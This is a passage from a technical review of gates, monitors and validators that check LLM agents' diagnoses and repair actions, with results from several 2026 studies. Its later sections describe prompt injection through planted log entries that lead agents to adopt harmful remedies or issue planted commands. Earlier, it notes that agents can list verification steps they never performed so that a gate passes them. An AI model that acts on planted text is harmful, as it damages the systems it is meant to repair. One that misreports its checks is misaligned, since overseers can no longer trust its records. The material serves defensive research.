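PROBE gives its advice once, before the retry begins. In *AgentTether*, most of the same researchers (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how long agents follow such advice. They listed the concrete instructions, such as a tool to avoid or a step to complete, in each of 173 retries that had started with guidance. Immediately after reading the guidance, 99% of the agents were following it. By the fifth tool call, 71% had broken no instruction, and by the thirteenth, fewer than half had broken none. This measure is strict, since one violation counts against the rest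 of the run. It still shows that a guidance gate controls an agent only weakly, because most of these agents broke instructions even though they had received them.

AgentTether therefore monitors the retry as well. After each tool result, and before accepting a text reply, it checks for repeated calls, drift from the goal and skipped corrective steps. It can then add a short correction to the tool result or send one as a message. Each correction requires a specific warning sign and support from the existing guidance. Corrections must also be spaced out, and the system chooses the least disruptive form. These guards resemble a rule-based gate, although a language model confirms some of the warning signs.

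An agent running on Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of 261 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, then had up to three retries at each failed task. Banking, which has the longest tasks and the strictest rules, accounted for 83 of the failures.

| Help with the retries | All 123 tasks | 83 banking tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.09% | 26.51% |
| Evaluator's feedback | 39.02% | 20.48% |
| The agent's own reflections | 44.72% | 26.51% |
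| AgentTether's guidance before each retry | 60.16% | 46.99% |
| The same guidance, plus corrections during the run | 69.11% | 59.04% |

The first row is a plain retry, a control that PROBE's evaluation lacks. Retrying alone solved 43% of the tasks, and retrying with the evaluator's feedback solved five fewer, a difference that may be chance. It is therefore uncertain whether PROBE's feedback-only arm can substitute for a plain retry. The rates in the two studies are not comparable because the tasks and the number of retries differ.

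Corrections during the run also harmed some tasks. On the banking tasks, 13 were solved only with corrections and 3 only without them, a net gain that is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 14 failed airline tasks, two were solved only with corrections and two only without them. The agent received an average of 11 corrections on the 13 banking tasks that were helped and 29 on the 3 that were harmed. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated warnings about a necessary action could make the agent plan again instead of carrying it out. The harmed tasks may also have had more corrections partly because an agent that is already struggling triggers more warnings.

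AgentTether includes a detector that is relevant to the grounding check. The detector is trained on successful runs and marks unusual steps to show the diagnosing model where to look. Without it, AgentTether still gave guidance and corrections but solved only 46.3% of the tasks, barely more than plain retries. Advice that points to the wrong part of a run seems to help very little. The study did not test AgentTether without the three guards, so it does not show what they contribute.

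### Sentry: repairs that have worked before

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that watches an agent's recent steps and learns from earlier repairs. If an action does not fit the format that the environment requires, a fixed check catches it and the agent has to write a valid one. A language model diagnoses loops and unsupported reasoning, retrieves up to five lessons from earlier failures of the same kind and advises the agent. Ten steps later, the model judges whether the agent has recovered, and the system stores a new lesson only if the agent has.

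With the small model Qwen3.5-9B in every role, Sentry raised the average score on WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 0.170 to 0.468. It raised the share of solved tasks from 20% to 30% on a 50-task sample from SWE-bench Lite. It also improved results on the other two benchmarks, AppWorld and a version of Mind2Web.

When Sentry gave advice at every scheduled point without first checking whether the agent needed it, the WebShop score fell to 0.136, below the agent's score with no help. On AppWorld, where agents work with simulated apps, the score also fell below that of the unaided agent. Filtering advice can evidently determine whether it helps or harms. But this filter relies on a model's judgement, so the result supports selective advice without showing that fixed rules would select as well. Sentry also has a fixed format check, which can catch a malformed action but not a false diagnosis.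 Removing this check and the corrections it triggers lowered the WebShop score to 0.297.

Storing lessons only from successful repairs also helped. When Sentry kept lessons from unsuccessful repairs too, its WebShop score was 0.343. Even sound lessons lowered the score when they were out of place. In a separate test, the score fell from 0.364 to 0.296 when the agent saw the whole collection from the start, as well as the relevant entries when it failed.

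Ji and colleagues also measured how often individual pieces of advice did harm. At 200 points where Sentry intervened, they copied the agent's state and let one copy continue with the advice and the other without it. With the advice, 60.5% of copies recovered from the immediate problem, compared with 33.5% without it. The final score was better with the advice in 74 pairs, equal in 101 and worse in 25. Each copy ran only once, and even two copies without advice would sometimes finish with different scores, so the true number of cases in which the advice did harm could be higher or lower than 25 by an unknown amount. PROBE's evaluation has no comparable count.

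### ReplayRCA: scoring a diagnosis by its effect

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, dealt with this randomness by adding a placebo. Their benchmark simulates the back office of an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and send emails. A model reads the record of a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue alone, five times. It then does the same with the agent's original action. If t is the chosen step, a′ the replacement and a the original action, the score is

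causal repair = success rate after (t, a′) − success rate after (t, a)

The subtraction removes recoveries that would have happened anyway, which are common. Restarting the agent at a random step without changing its action led to success in 27.7% of continuations.

In one of the failed runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Nine of 13 models chose to rewrite the email. For seven of them, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five with the original email, for a score of +80 points. Another model changed the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes in five with the original refund, for a score of −60. A gate that checked only whether the order existed and whether the agent was allowed to issue refunds would have passed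 this harmful change, because both were true.

On 62 failures, the 13 models scored between +32.3 and +51.3 points. No difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model could repair. A model's ability to repair failures correlated only loosely with how often it chose the same step as most other models (rank correlation 0.43). Agreement with a label, such as PROBE's 65.37%, is therefore a rough guide to whether a diagnosis is useful.

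In a second test, five models supervised runs as they happened. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let the agent proceed or replace the action, and it could intervene once per run. It did not know whether the run would fail. Every intervention carried a 5-point penalty, so one that changed nothing scored −5. Diagnoses made after the fact carried no penalty.

Over 62 failing and 25 succeeding runs, the supervisors' net scores ranged from +18.1 to +29.1. GPT-6.1 Sol did well at explaining failures afterwards, gaining +45.2 points, but as a live supervisor it gained only +30.6 on the same failures, before the penalty was subtracted to get its net score. Its live interventions often came early and told the agent to read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference between the two tests.

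The supervisors intervened needlessly in between 1 and 8 of the 25 successful runs and did almost no damage there. This result is better than the collapse that Vasudev and colleagues observed, but Canale and Soulis had kept only successes that the agent could repeat in at least four of five restarts, and such runs are hard to disrupt. The benchmark also uses only small agents and one simulated business, and it measures the effect of replacing an agent's action, not of giving written advice that the agent may ignore.

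### An experiment that isolates the gate

None of these studies switches a deterministic guidance gate on and off while keeping everything else fixed. *Agentic4PDM* (2026) comes close. Its system for finding faults in industrial machines has one gate that ties each measurement to a stated question and another that limits how much each result can influence the diagnosis. Removing both gates reduced accuracy by 10.9 points, but no agent acted on the diagnoses.

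*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares four conditions with the same model, tasks and tools, a design suitable for testing action gates. The first condition has no gate. In the second, the gate checks each proposed change and records failures but lets the change through. In the third, the agent gets up to two chances to correct a rejected change, and in the fourth, the gate blocks a change that still fails. The second condition is especially useful because it shows which changes the gate would have blocked and what happened when they went through.

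For a guidance gate, researchers could save one diagnosis for each failed run and use it in every arm:

| Arm | What the agent reads before its retry | What the arm helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | Nothing new | How often the agent recovers anyway |
| Ungated advice | The advice in the gate's four-part form, with nothing refused | The value of the advice |
| Gated advice | The same text, except where the gate refuses or narrows it | The effect of the gate |
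| Random refusals | The same text, with as many refusals as the gate made, but at random | Whether the gate refuses the right advice |

The ungated arm has to use the four-part form because PROBE's gate both rewrites advice and refuses it, and comparing gated guidance with a raw diagnosis would mix the two effects. The random arm is needed because giving less advice may itself help or hurt. In a similar control by Wang and colleagues, showing an agent 12 randomly chosen actions instead of the full list cut its success rate from 54.5% to 25.4%, so restriction alone could not explain their gains.

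Such an experiment would need many runs. Suppose the gate refuses a fifth of the advice in a study of PROBE's size, or about 51 cases. In the other 206, the agent reads the same text with or without the gate. If the refusals raised recovery from 10% to 20% in those 51 cases, the gate would add about five recoveries, or 2 percentage points overall, and chance could easily hide an effect that small. Concentrating on the refused cases and replaying each several times with and without the advice, as ReplayRCA does, would be more efficient. The results would also give the gate's rates of false passes and false blocks. The evaluator should check for damage to other services as well as for success. If the agent will have to guess when it has failed, the sample should include runs that were going to succeed.

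Engineers could first test grounding and scope rules on existing results, without running an agent again. The 13 models in ReplayRCA produced 792 valid proposals, each with a measured effect on the agent's success, so engineers could check whether the rules reject the harmful ones. The four-part actionability check would need new data, because the proposals contain no verification signal or boundary condition.

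Engineers can test the advice in a deployed system by withholding it for a while and recording what it would have been. *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) proposes such a test for a system that warns a coding assistant against rebuilding software that already exists. For 14 days, the system logs its warnings without showing them to the assistant, and a person and an agent separately judge whether the assistant then rebuilt something. The protocol sets the criteria in advance. Two or more rebuilds would support the warnings if there were fewer in the preceding 14 days at a similar workload. No rebuilds despite at least five withheld warnings would count against them, and any other result would be inconclusive.

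## Experiments that compare rule-based checks with other validators

Studies of guided retries rarely separate the effect of a gate from the effect of the advice it handles. Experiments on action gates come closer because researchers can test different validators with the same agent and compare the results. The broadest of these experiments, *OperAItor*, compares fixed rules, an LLM judge, simulation and no validation across 500 runs of a simulated chemical plant.

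### Five validators in one chemical plant

The plant turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies the product in a distillation column. The researchers built 20 scenarios from ten faults, including failed pumps, a leaking tank, a heater stuck at full power and a pressure sensor that reads too low. Half the scenarios have one fault and the rest have two or three. An independent safety system shuts the plant down if, for example, a tank runs almost dry. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

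The agent can start a spare pump, change a controller's target, change the feed rate or open certain emergency equipment. In every arm, software first rejects malformed commands. The arms differ in what happens next:

- No validation: the first well-formed proposal goes to the plant.
- LLM judge: a second call to the same model approves or rejects the proposal.
- Simulation: software copies the plant's exact state and runs the copy forward for 30 minutes with the proposed action. If no proposal would restore normal operation, it can still send the best one, provided that this improves on doing nothing.
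- ADMIT rules: the proposal must pass the gates T0 to T3, which Misra and colleagues designed to check the record, the evidence, the hazard and the agent's authority.
- ADMIT rules plus simulation: the proposal must also pass T4, which checks its simulated consequences.

After a rejection, the agent can try again, up to a total of four proposals per decision.

The researchers used two schedules. Under repeated decisions, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as the monitoring software detected a fault, which a language model diagnosed. Under event-driven decisions, the agent acted once when a fault appeared and again only after a new top-priority alarm or another pump failure. In this second schedule, a fixed program made the diagnosis, and the researchers used four small models, all well behind today's best.

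The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with the average time per decision in brackets.

| Validator | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 (21 s) | 7 (8 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (76 s) | 13 (138 s) |
| LLM judge | 11 (29 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (66 s) | 15 (164 s) |
| Simulation | 5 (167 s) | 7 (118 s) | 7 (336 s) | 7 (405 s) | 12 (109 s) |
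| ADMIT rules | 5 (42 s) | 5 (28 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (90 s) |
| ADMIT rules plus simulation | 6 (143 s) | 7 (99 s) | 7 (398 s) | 7 (361 s) | 9 (191 s) |

Under event-driven decisions, the ADMIT rules cut plant stops from 13 to 7 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 7 to 5 for GPT-5 nano. They made no difference for Mistral 7B and added one stop for Qwen3 8B. Across the three models other than Llama, each of the five arms stopped the plant in 20 or 21 of 60 runs, so the choice of validator hardly affected their combined total.

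This is probably because these agents had already saved most of what they could. Most of the arms failed in the same seven scenarios. Three involved the leaking tank and four a loss of cooling in the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid. For the four condenser cases, the researchers simulated a range of permitted actions one at a time and found none that kept the plant within its limits. Some combination of actions might have worked, but a validator that only accepts or rejects proposals cannot generate one.

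The LLM judge had no consistent effect. It saved one run for GPT-5 nano under event-driven decisions, changed nothing for Qwen and Mistral, and coincided with two extra stops in each of the other two conditions. Under repeated decisions, it approved some actions that led to a stop and rejected others that might have helped. Because the judge was the same model as the agent, it may have made the same errors.

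Validation made more difference for GPT-5 nano when the agent acted repeatedly. The plant stopped in nine scenarios without validation, compared with five under either the rules or the simulation. In one run, the reflux drum, a tank that collects liquid from the condenser, was leaking. The unvalidated agent lowered the drum's target level, which drained it faster, and the plant stopped at minute 23. With no agent, the plant would have run until about minute 46. An agent that acts more often has more chances to do damage, but the two schedules also differed in how the system diagnosed faults and explained rejections, so the number of decisions may not be the whole reason.

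The simulation had the advantage of a perfect copy of the plant, which no real operator has. But it looked only 30 minutes ahead, and some of the faults develop much more slowly. A degraded hydrogen vent, for instance, takes nearly three hours to stop the plant.

*OperAItor* also reports savings in dollars, but these mostly restate the number of stops, because each one carries an assumed charge of $20,000.

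The decision times had no effect on the results, because the researchers paused the plant while the agent and validator worked. They would matter in a real plant, because a failed reflux pump stops this plant 6.9 minutes after the fault begins, and Qwen3 8B with rules plus simulation averaged 6.6 minutes per decision. Every model decided faster with rules alone, but Qwen still took more than three and a half minutes. Most of that time was spent running the model on local hardware, so a faster machine would shorten it.

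### Other explanations for the improvement

The result for Llama is the best evidence for the ADMIT rules, but refusals explain less of it than of any other result. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, the unvalidated agent did nothing. With the ADMIT rules, it started the spare pump within two and a half minutes. A gate that only refuses commands cannot produce this change, because the agent had issued no bad command to refuse. These four scenarios could account for four of the six stops avoided.

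Something else in the ADMIT arm must therefore have prompted the command. Under ADMIT, the agent must record the hazard, the evidence and the checks it has made, which may have led a weak model towards a definite action. The remedies suggested in the rejection messages may also have helped. Both ADMIT arms also used a language model to plan the response, and the researchers warn that the other arms may have used a different planner. Any of these could have improved the proposals before a gate judged them.

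An experimental arm in which the gate records its verdict but lets the command through, as in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, would help separate the explanations. If Llama still started the spare pumps, the form or the planner would explain the result, rather than the refusals.

Each combination of model, validator and scenario also ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops could easily disappear on a second run. Llama's difference of six stops is harder to attribute to chance. If the ADMIT rules prevented six stops and caused none, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time. But this was the largest difference among several comparisons, and the largest is the most likely to be partly due to chance.

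### Inadmissible proposals and corrected records

The researchers tested the gates more directly by writing 20 proposals that were meant to fail, one for each scenario. The gates blocked 12 of them. T0, the check of the record, blocked four that would have bypassed a protective function. T1 blocked six proposals for emergency cooling or a gas release that lacked the required evidence. T3 blocked two that skipped steps in the procedure for changing a controller's target.

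*OperAItor* does not account for the other eight proposals. If the gates admitted them, the false-pass rate was 40% on proposals designed to be caught. But some may have been acceptable in their scenario, such as a request to release gas when the pressure really was high. The published totals fit both explanations. The gates also admitted all 20 records from an idealised policy that always chose an admissible action or called for help. This result is reassuring about false blocks, although a real agent's records are worse than those of the idealised policy.

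In the runs with agents, the ADMIT arms often rejected a proposal because a procedure step was missing or out of order, or because the agent had cited evidence that was not in the ledger. The agent could then correct the record and resubmit the same command. The event-driven version explicitly allowed this and checked the new record without treating the command as a new intervention.

If the agent tries to lower a controller's target without listing the step of verifying the measurement, the gate rejects the command and names the missing step. This leads to a useful check if the agent then verifies the measurement. But the agent may only add the step to its list, in which case the same command passes and the record includes a check that the agent never did. The gate can tell these cases apart only if it can confirm the step from the plant's own data.

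How much this matters depends on how often an unchanged command passed on a later attempt and what it then did to the plant. *OperAItor* does not report either, but the researchers have published every model request and every gate decision, so others could work out both. A high rate of such passes would suggest that the agent mainly learned from the rules how to fill in forms, which would still be useful if filling them in made it consider the spare pump.

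### Evidence routes fixed in advance

Giving the agent better information may not remove the need for gates. In a small additional test on six scenarios that had gone badly, OperAItor gave the agents descriptions of the control loops, an operating manual and notes on how the process behaves, but none of this helped consistently. In several trials, the agents kept asking to send more liquid from the drum back to the column while the drum was running dry.

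*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) compared information with enforcement on a larger scale. Its agents check a record, such as a software vulnerability report, and state the strongest conclusion it supports, but do not repair anything. This is close to what a grounding check does.

In their example, a company accepts a vulnerability report for investigation if the report has a description and one of the following:

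- a severity rating, and an advisory that a curator has reviewed
- a link to a published security advisory

If the agent finds that no curator has reviewed the advisory, it could wrongly accept the report. It could also stop too soon and state only that a description exists, when checking the link would have justified acceptance.

Khosravi and Huo call each sufficient combination of checks an evidence route. PRIME fixes the routes before the agent can run any check, so a failed check cannot lead anyone to rewrite the requirements. Separate software keeps a ledger in which each condition is unknown, true or false. If z is the ledger and c a conclusion, the software reports c only if

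some route to c, or to a stronger conclusion, is complete in z.

PRIME also directs the search. The software finds the strongest conclusion that the agent could still reach with its remaining tool calls, picks the open route to it that needs the fewest calls, and shows the agent which checks are missing. If the agent stops early, an optional feature called completion runs the missing checks.

The guarantee is that no behaviour by the agent can make PRIME report a conclusion without a complete route. It assumes that the software records results faithfully and that its report contains nothing beyond the authorised conclusions. The guarantee is about recorded support and not about truth, and the paper gives a bound that connects the two:

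Pr(user sees a false conclusion) ≤ Pr(the rules are wrong) + Pr(a recorded result is wrong)

With completion, PRIME also finds the strongest conclusion that is true, but only under stricter requirements. The conclusions must form a single scale from weak to strong. The rules must be correct, every check must return the true value, and the software must have the locations to check. Enough tool calls must remain to settle every open condition on the routes to the right conclusion and to all stronger ones.

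That last condition can require extra checks. Khosravi and Huo give an example in which two checks would establish the right conclusion, but PRIME tests a stronger conclusion first and uses three checks to rule it out. If it is limited to four calls, it therefore reports the weakest conclusion, and it needs five to reach the right one. An agent with little time during an outage might do better to start with a less ambitious diagnosis.

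### Refusing and directing

The main test ran Qwen2.5-32B, an old model by current standards, on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. A correct conclusion scored 33.3, 66.7 or 100, depending on its strength, and anything else scored 0. The highest possible average was 59.2, because the records did not always support the strongest conclusion and sometimes supported none.

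| What the agent had | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements, the routes and its own check results, with no gate | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| The same, with a gate that only refuses | 0% | 30.1 |
| The gate, plus directions to useful checks | 0% | 45.5 |
| The gate and directions, plus completion | 0% | 59.2 |

More information made unjustified conclusions more common. An agent with only the request and the tools reached an unjustified conclusion in 13.0% of tasks, about half the rate of the agent that could see everything. The agent that could see everything also stated conclusions far more often, which gave it more chances to state an unjustified one. In 67 cases, it stated a conclusion even though its ledger recorded a failed check on every route to that conclusion.

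The zeros in the table follow from the benchmark's design. Its answer key uses the same rules as the gate, and its checks always return the right value, so Khosravi and Huo could prove in advance that the rate would be zero. The 26.7% also reflects how they built the tasks, because 199 of the 480 include a requirement that the record could not meet. The scores are more informative because no theorem determines how refusal alone affects them.

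Refusal alone lowered the average score from 38.0 to 30.1. The agent tended to stop at the first conclusion the gate allowed, regardless of its remaining budget. By the cost-benefit condition for gates, this loss is worthwhile only if an unjustified conclusion does enough harm. The gate lost 7.9 points on average and prevented an unjustified conclusion in 26.7% of tasks, so it breaks even when each such conclusion does about 30 points of harm, slightly less than the value of the weakest correct conclusion. When the gate also gave directions, the score was higher than with no gate, so there was no trade-off.

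Part of the gain came from the software rather than the agent. When the agent stopped without an accepted conclusion, the software reported the strongest conclusion that the ledger supported. These reports accounted for 35.0 of the 45.5 points that PRIME scored without completion.

Khosravi and Huo also calculated the highest score that any filter could achieve if it ran after the agent had finished. They assumed a perfect checker and unlimited retries, and got 43.5. Like any gate that reads a finished diagnosis, such a filter can correct what the agent says about its evidence but cannot collect more.

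Allowing weaker conclusions also raised the score, which fell to 8.1 when the gate admitted only the strongest conclusion in each task and otherwise made the agent abstain. A gate that can narrow a diagnosis to the supported part therefore scores much higher than one that can only accept or reject the whole diagnosis.

A model-based verifier did worse on both measures. Khosravi and Huo adapted a published system called GLEAN, in which a model rates each step of the agent's work and a statistical formula turns the ratings into a probability that the conclusion is correct. The adapted verifier accepted 311 of 338 supported conclusions but also 69 of 128 unsupported ones. Unjustified conclusions remained in 14.4% of tasks, and the score was 35.0. The comparison favors the rules because the benchmark defines a correct answer by rules that software can run. Three other rule-based designs also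 produced no unjustified conclusions and scored between 38.7 and 52.0. The researchers built their own versions of all these systems, so the originals might score differently.

A fixed script with no language model also scored 59.2, so the agent adds nothing when the rules are complete and the software knows where each fact is. The agent became useful when each condition had three possible locations and tool calls were scarce. In that setting, PRIME without completion scored 51.5, compared with 40.3 for a script that tried the locations in order. With twice as many tool calls allowed, the script scored higher, 58.5 to 48.8, because the agent stopped too early.

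### When the evidence or the rules are wrong

The rate of unjustified conclusions was no longer zero when a language model had to judge some of the evidence. In 240 further tasks, the agent read a passage and recorded whether it met a condition, such as whether a clinical trial admitted only adults. It had to support each judgment with a word-for-word quotation from the passage. Of the 298 judgments that the software accepted, 30 were wrong, and 4.6% of tasks ended with an unjustified conclusion. The rate was about the same without a gate, at 4.2%. When the gate only refused and gave no directions, the rate was 1.7%. Directions raised it because they led the agent to make more judgments.

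Khosravi and Huo then asked the same model to judge each passage again without seeing its earlier answer, and accepted a judgment only if the two judgments agreed. Unjustified conclusions fell to 0.8% of tasks, but the score also fell, from 57.5 to 55.1. The second reading blocked 65 judgments, of which 46 were correct.

Wrong rules caused a different failure. Khosravi and Huo had a language model turn a US regulation on reporting clinical-trial results into evidence routes. A script applied these routes to 1,999 trial registrations, and 70 of its conclusions were stronger than those of an independent tracker. In 55 of these cases, the sponsor had filed a certificate that can extend the deadline, but the generated rules omitted the extension.

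On a sample of 600 registrations, PRIME with completion made the same kind of error in 3.2% of cases, while the agent with no gate made none. The agent avoided the error because it usually stopped at a weaker conclusion, where the missing rule did no harm, not because it had better knowledge of the law. Completion followed the faulty rules further, so the missing rule caused errors more often. A system that uses rules to reach stronger diagnoses therefore needs better rules than one that only uses them to hold diagnoses back.

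### A rule that makes the agent read

Some gates need very little knowledge of the subject. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) studies agents that answer questions by combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. A search returns short extracts, and agents often answered from these without making the extra call needed to read a passage in full. The paper's rule, READ-GATE, rejects a final answer if the agent has not read any passage in full, and prompts it to read a promising one first.

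The rule does not check which passage the agent reads or whether the answer follows from it. Roh and Han changed only the rule and kept the model, the search tool and the questions the same, which isolates the rule's effect. They ran GPT-5 mini at two levels of reasoning effort.

| Question set | Accuracy at minimal effort | With the rule | Change at medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.6% | 82.8% | 0 points |
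| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% | 69.7% | −7 points |
| MuSiQue | 34.2% | 43.6% | −4 points |

At minimal effort, with 1,000 questions in each set, the improvements were too large to be chance. They were largest where the agent had most often skipped the reading. On questions the agent would otherwise have answered without reading, the rule raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points.

At medium effort, the agent already read more reliably, and the rule didn't help. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it did harm. The share of runs that reached the ten-step limit rose from 15% to 35%, and the rule turned eight correct answers into wrong ones, all in runs where the agent ran out of steps. With only 100 questions per set, the effect sizes are rough, but the cause is clear enough. Even a sensible requirement uses up some of the agent's limited steps. Before adding the rule, a team could check its logs for how often the agent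 searches and then answers without reading.

More reasoning does not always make the rule unnecessary. When Roh and Han gave another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a budget for hidden reasoning, the model skipped the reading more often on all three sets and got fewer answers right.

Two further controls help to explain why enforcement worked. A stricter instruction in the prompt made agents skip the reading less often but did not match the rule's gain in accuracy. In the other control, when an agent tried to answer without reading, the software pasted in the text of the top search result. This changed accuracy by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points on the three sets, compared with +3.2, +5.3 and +9.4 for the rule. Some agents thanked the software for the text, asked whether they should reconsider, and never gave an answer. Making the agent fetch the evidence itself seems to work better than supplying it,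 though Roh and Han consider this only the most likely explanation, not a settled one.

The rule also depends on a good search engine. Where the researchers could check, 94% of the passages that agents read because of the rule contained relevant evidence. A repair agent that has to open a log before it acts might easily open the wrong one and still satisfy the rule.

### Letting a model overrule the rules

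In the designs so far, a fixed rule can veto a model. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite design, in which a model can overrule fixed rules in certain cases. The system examines a support assistant's answers about the supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory. When an answer is poor, the system has to work out why, such as whether the documentation lacks the information or the search missed it, so that the right team can fix the problem.

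In the system Jiang and colleagues tested, the first matching rule in an ordered list of 28 determines the initial diagnosis. A model judge then reviews it. Unlike the judge in OperAItor, this one can gather new evidence by searching the documentation and reading pages. Jiang and colleagues tried several ways of combining the rules and the judge, and compared the resulting diagnoses with those of human experts.

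| Who decides | Agreement with experts, 99 development cases | Agreement, 45 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| The rules alone | 73% | 64% |
| The judge alone | 80% | 71% |
| The judge, if its confidence is at least 0.8 | 77% | 67% |
| The judge, if one of the rules it may overturn made the diagnosis | 81% | 71% |

In AskALCF, the judge did better than the rules. This is consistent with OperAItor, where the judge had only the information the agent already had. Some of the rules in AskALCF draw conclusions from missing evidence, and a judge that can look for that evidence has an advantage. The judge was less reliable when a rule relied on positive evidence.

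Jiang and colleagues therefore let the judge overturn only seven classes of rule, whose inputs it can check independently. In all other cases, the system records the judge's disagreement for a person to review. The judge's confidence was a poor guide to when it should overrule the rules, partly because its confidence was often highest when it already agreed with them.

The held-out sample is too small to choose between the better methods. The gap between 64% and 71% is three cases, and the judge alone did as well as the judge under restrictions. The restricted version also wrongly blamed missing documentation five times, compared with once for the judge alone, which could lead staff to write pages that already exist. Jiang and colleagues chose the restrictions for practical reasons. Engineers can inspect the seven conditions, and the conditions limit the damage if a later version of the judge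 is worse.

The system's diagnoses varied between runs even though its rules were fixed. A language model rewrites each question before the software searches the documentation, and its wording differed from run to run even at the setting meant to prevent this. These differences changed 16% of the final diagnoses. Jiang and colleagues now save the model's wording and reuse it to compare two versions of the rules on identical inputs.

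## Tests in which the evidence is false or planted

A grounding check relies on accurate records, but logs often contain text written by outsiders. When someone tries to log in to the shop under an unknown username, the error log may record whatever they typed. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) list other fields that an outsider can fill, such as the requested web address and the browser name sent with the request. So an attacker can put a sentence in the log without breaking into anything. If that sentence gives a false cause for a fault, a diagnosis that repeats it passes the check because it traces to a real record. All proofs about gates assume that the gate's observations are true, and a false log entry violates that assumption.

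### How often planted records work

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, planted records in AIOpsLab, the test environment that PROBE's port example comes from. Each record contained a plausible but false explanation for a burst of web errors and a harmful remedy. The remedy was to add an untrusted software source, return to a version with a known security hole, or weaken a security setting. In 180 trials with two agent designs running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old models, the agents adopted the attacker's remedy 90% of the time. The better-defended combination, GPT-4.1 with the more careful design, still failed in 82% of trials.

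No attack succeeded when Pasquini and colleagues planted standard texts telling the model to ignore its instructions. The false explanations probably worked because they appeared to help the agent with its task. Two programs built to detect planted instructions missed all of the false explanations, and a third caught 15%. The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis, such as the exact version of the web server, which the attacker had not supplied. A gate that checked those details would have found them correct.

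In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested whether models would run commands planted in cloud logs and error reports. Each model read 32 planted records five times, and the test software intercepted every command before it could run.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Flagged the planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6.3% |
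| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 8.8% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 71.9% |

Shah ran the tests in April 2026, and all eight models are now well behind the best, so the rates are a poor guide to current agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the last row, never issued a planted command and usually flagged the planted text, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 of 160 trials. It issued no dangerous commands in 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it even though it often flagged it. Devstral's output justified one planted command with the words "The resolution is documented in the logs", which would satisfy a rule that only requires a citation.

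An instruction to report findings without making repairs cut the rate at which models issued the planted command to 2% or less for every model except Llama, which still issued it in 30% of trials. But a repair agent cannot work under that instruction.

Planted text can also persuade a model that nothing is wrong. Pandey and Bhujang had GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, read records of attacks that contained text meant to make them look harmless. Across 48 combinations of planted text, defense and task, the planted text succeeded 26.6% of the time on average with no defense and 11.8% with the strongest. Summaries were the most vulnerable. One kind of planted text succeeded in 96% of them, usually because the model left out the recorded attack or played it down. It still succeeded in 38% when the model had to choose from fixed templates. An action gate can't help here because the agent proposes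 no action. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model advise inaction only with explicit evidence that software can check, which extends the grounding check to the claim that there is no fault.

Irrelevant evidence can mislead an agent even when no attacker planted it. When *SREGym* added unrelated disturbances to its test systems, the rate of correct diagnoses fell for every combination of agent and model.

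### Cleaning the telemetry

Telemetry has a regular structure, so software can often remove outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield to do this. Before deployment, it sends a harmless marker through the application's inputs and searches the telemetry for it to find the fields that outsiders can fill. A language model then drafts a pattern for each kind of entry with such a field, and software tests the pattern. During operation, fixed software finds matching entries and replaces the outsider's text with a label such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused fifty errors.

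With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded. The tool strengthens the grounding check by keeping planted sentences from reaching the agent and the gate, so a diagnosis cannot cite them.

Cleaning the telemetry made little difference in a test without attacks, where an agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs with the raw version and 17 of 36 with the cleaned one. But the tasks involved only two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and neither depends on what visitors type. If an oddly formatted order were crashing the shop's checkout, the agent might need to see that order.

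AIOpsShield fails if the setup misses an input or if an entry has no structure that a pattern can capture. It also leaves numbers unchanged, and an attacker can influence them by causing real errors. In the study, the attackers' own requests produced enough errors to set off the alert that started the agent. *PocketAgents* (2026), a library of agents that defend computer networks, acknowledges the same weakness. Its software validates an agent's report before acting on it, but attackers can influence the telemetry through their ordinary behavior. The software measures whether the report was grounded only afterwards.

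### Marking who could have written each field

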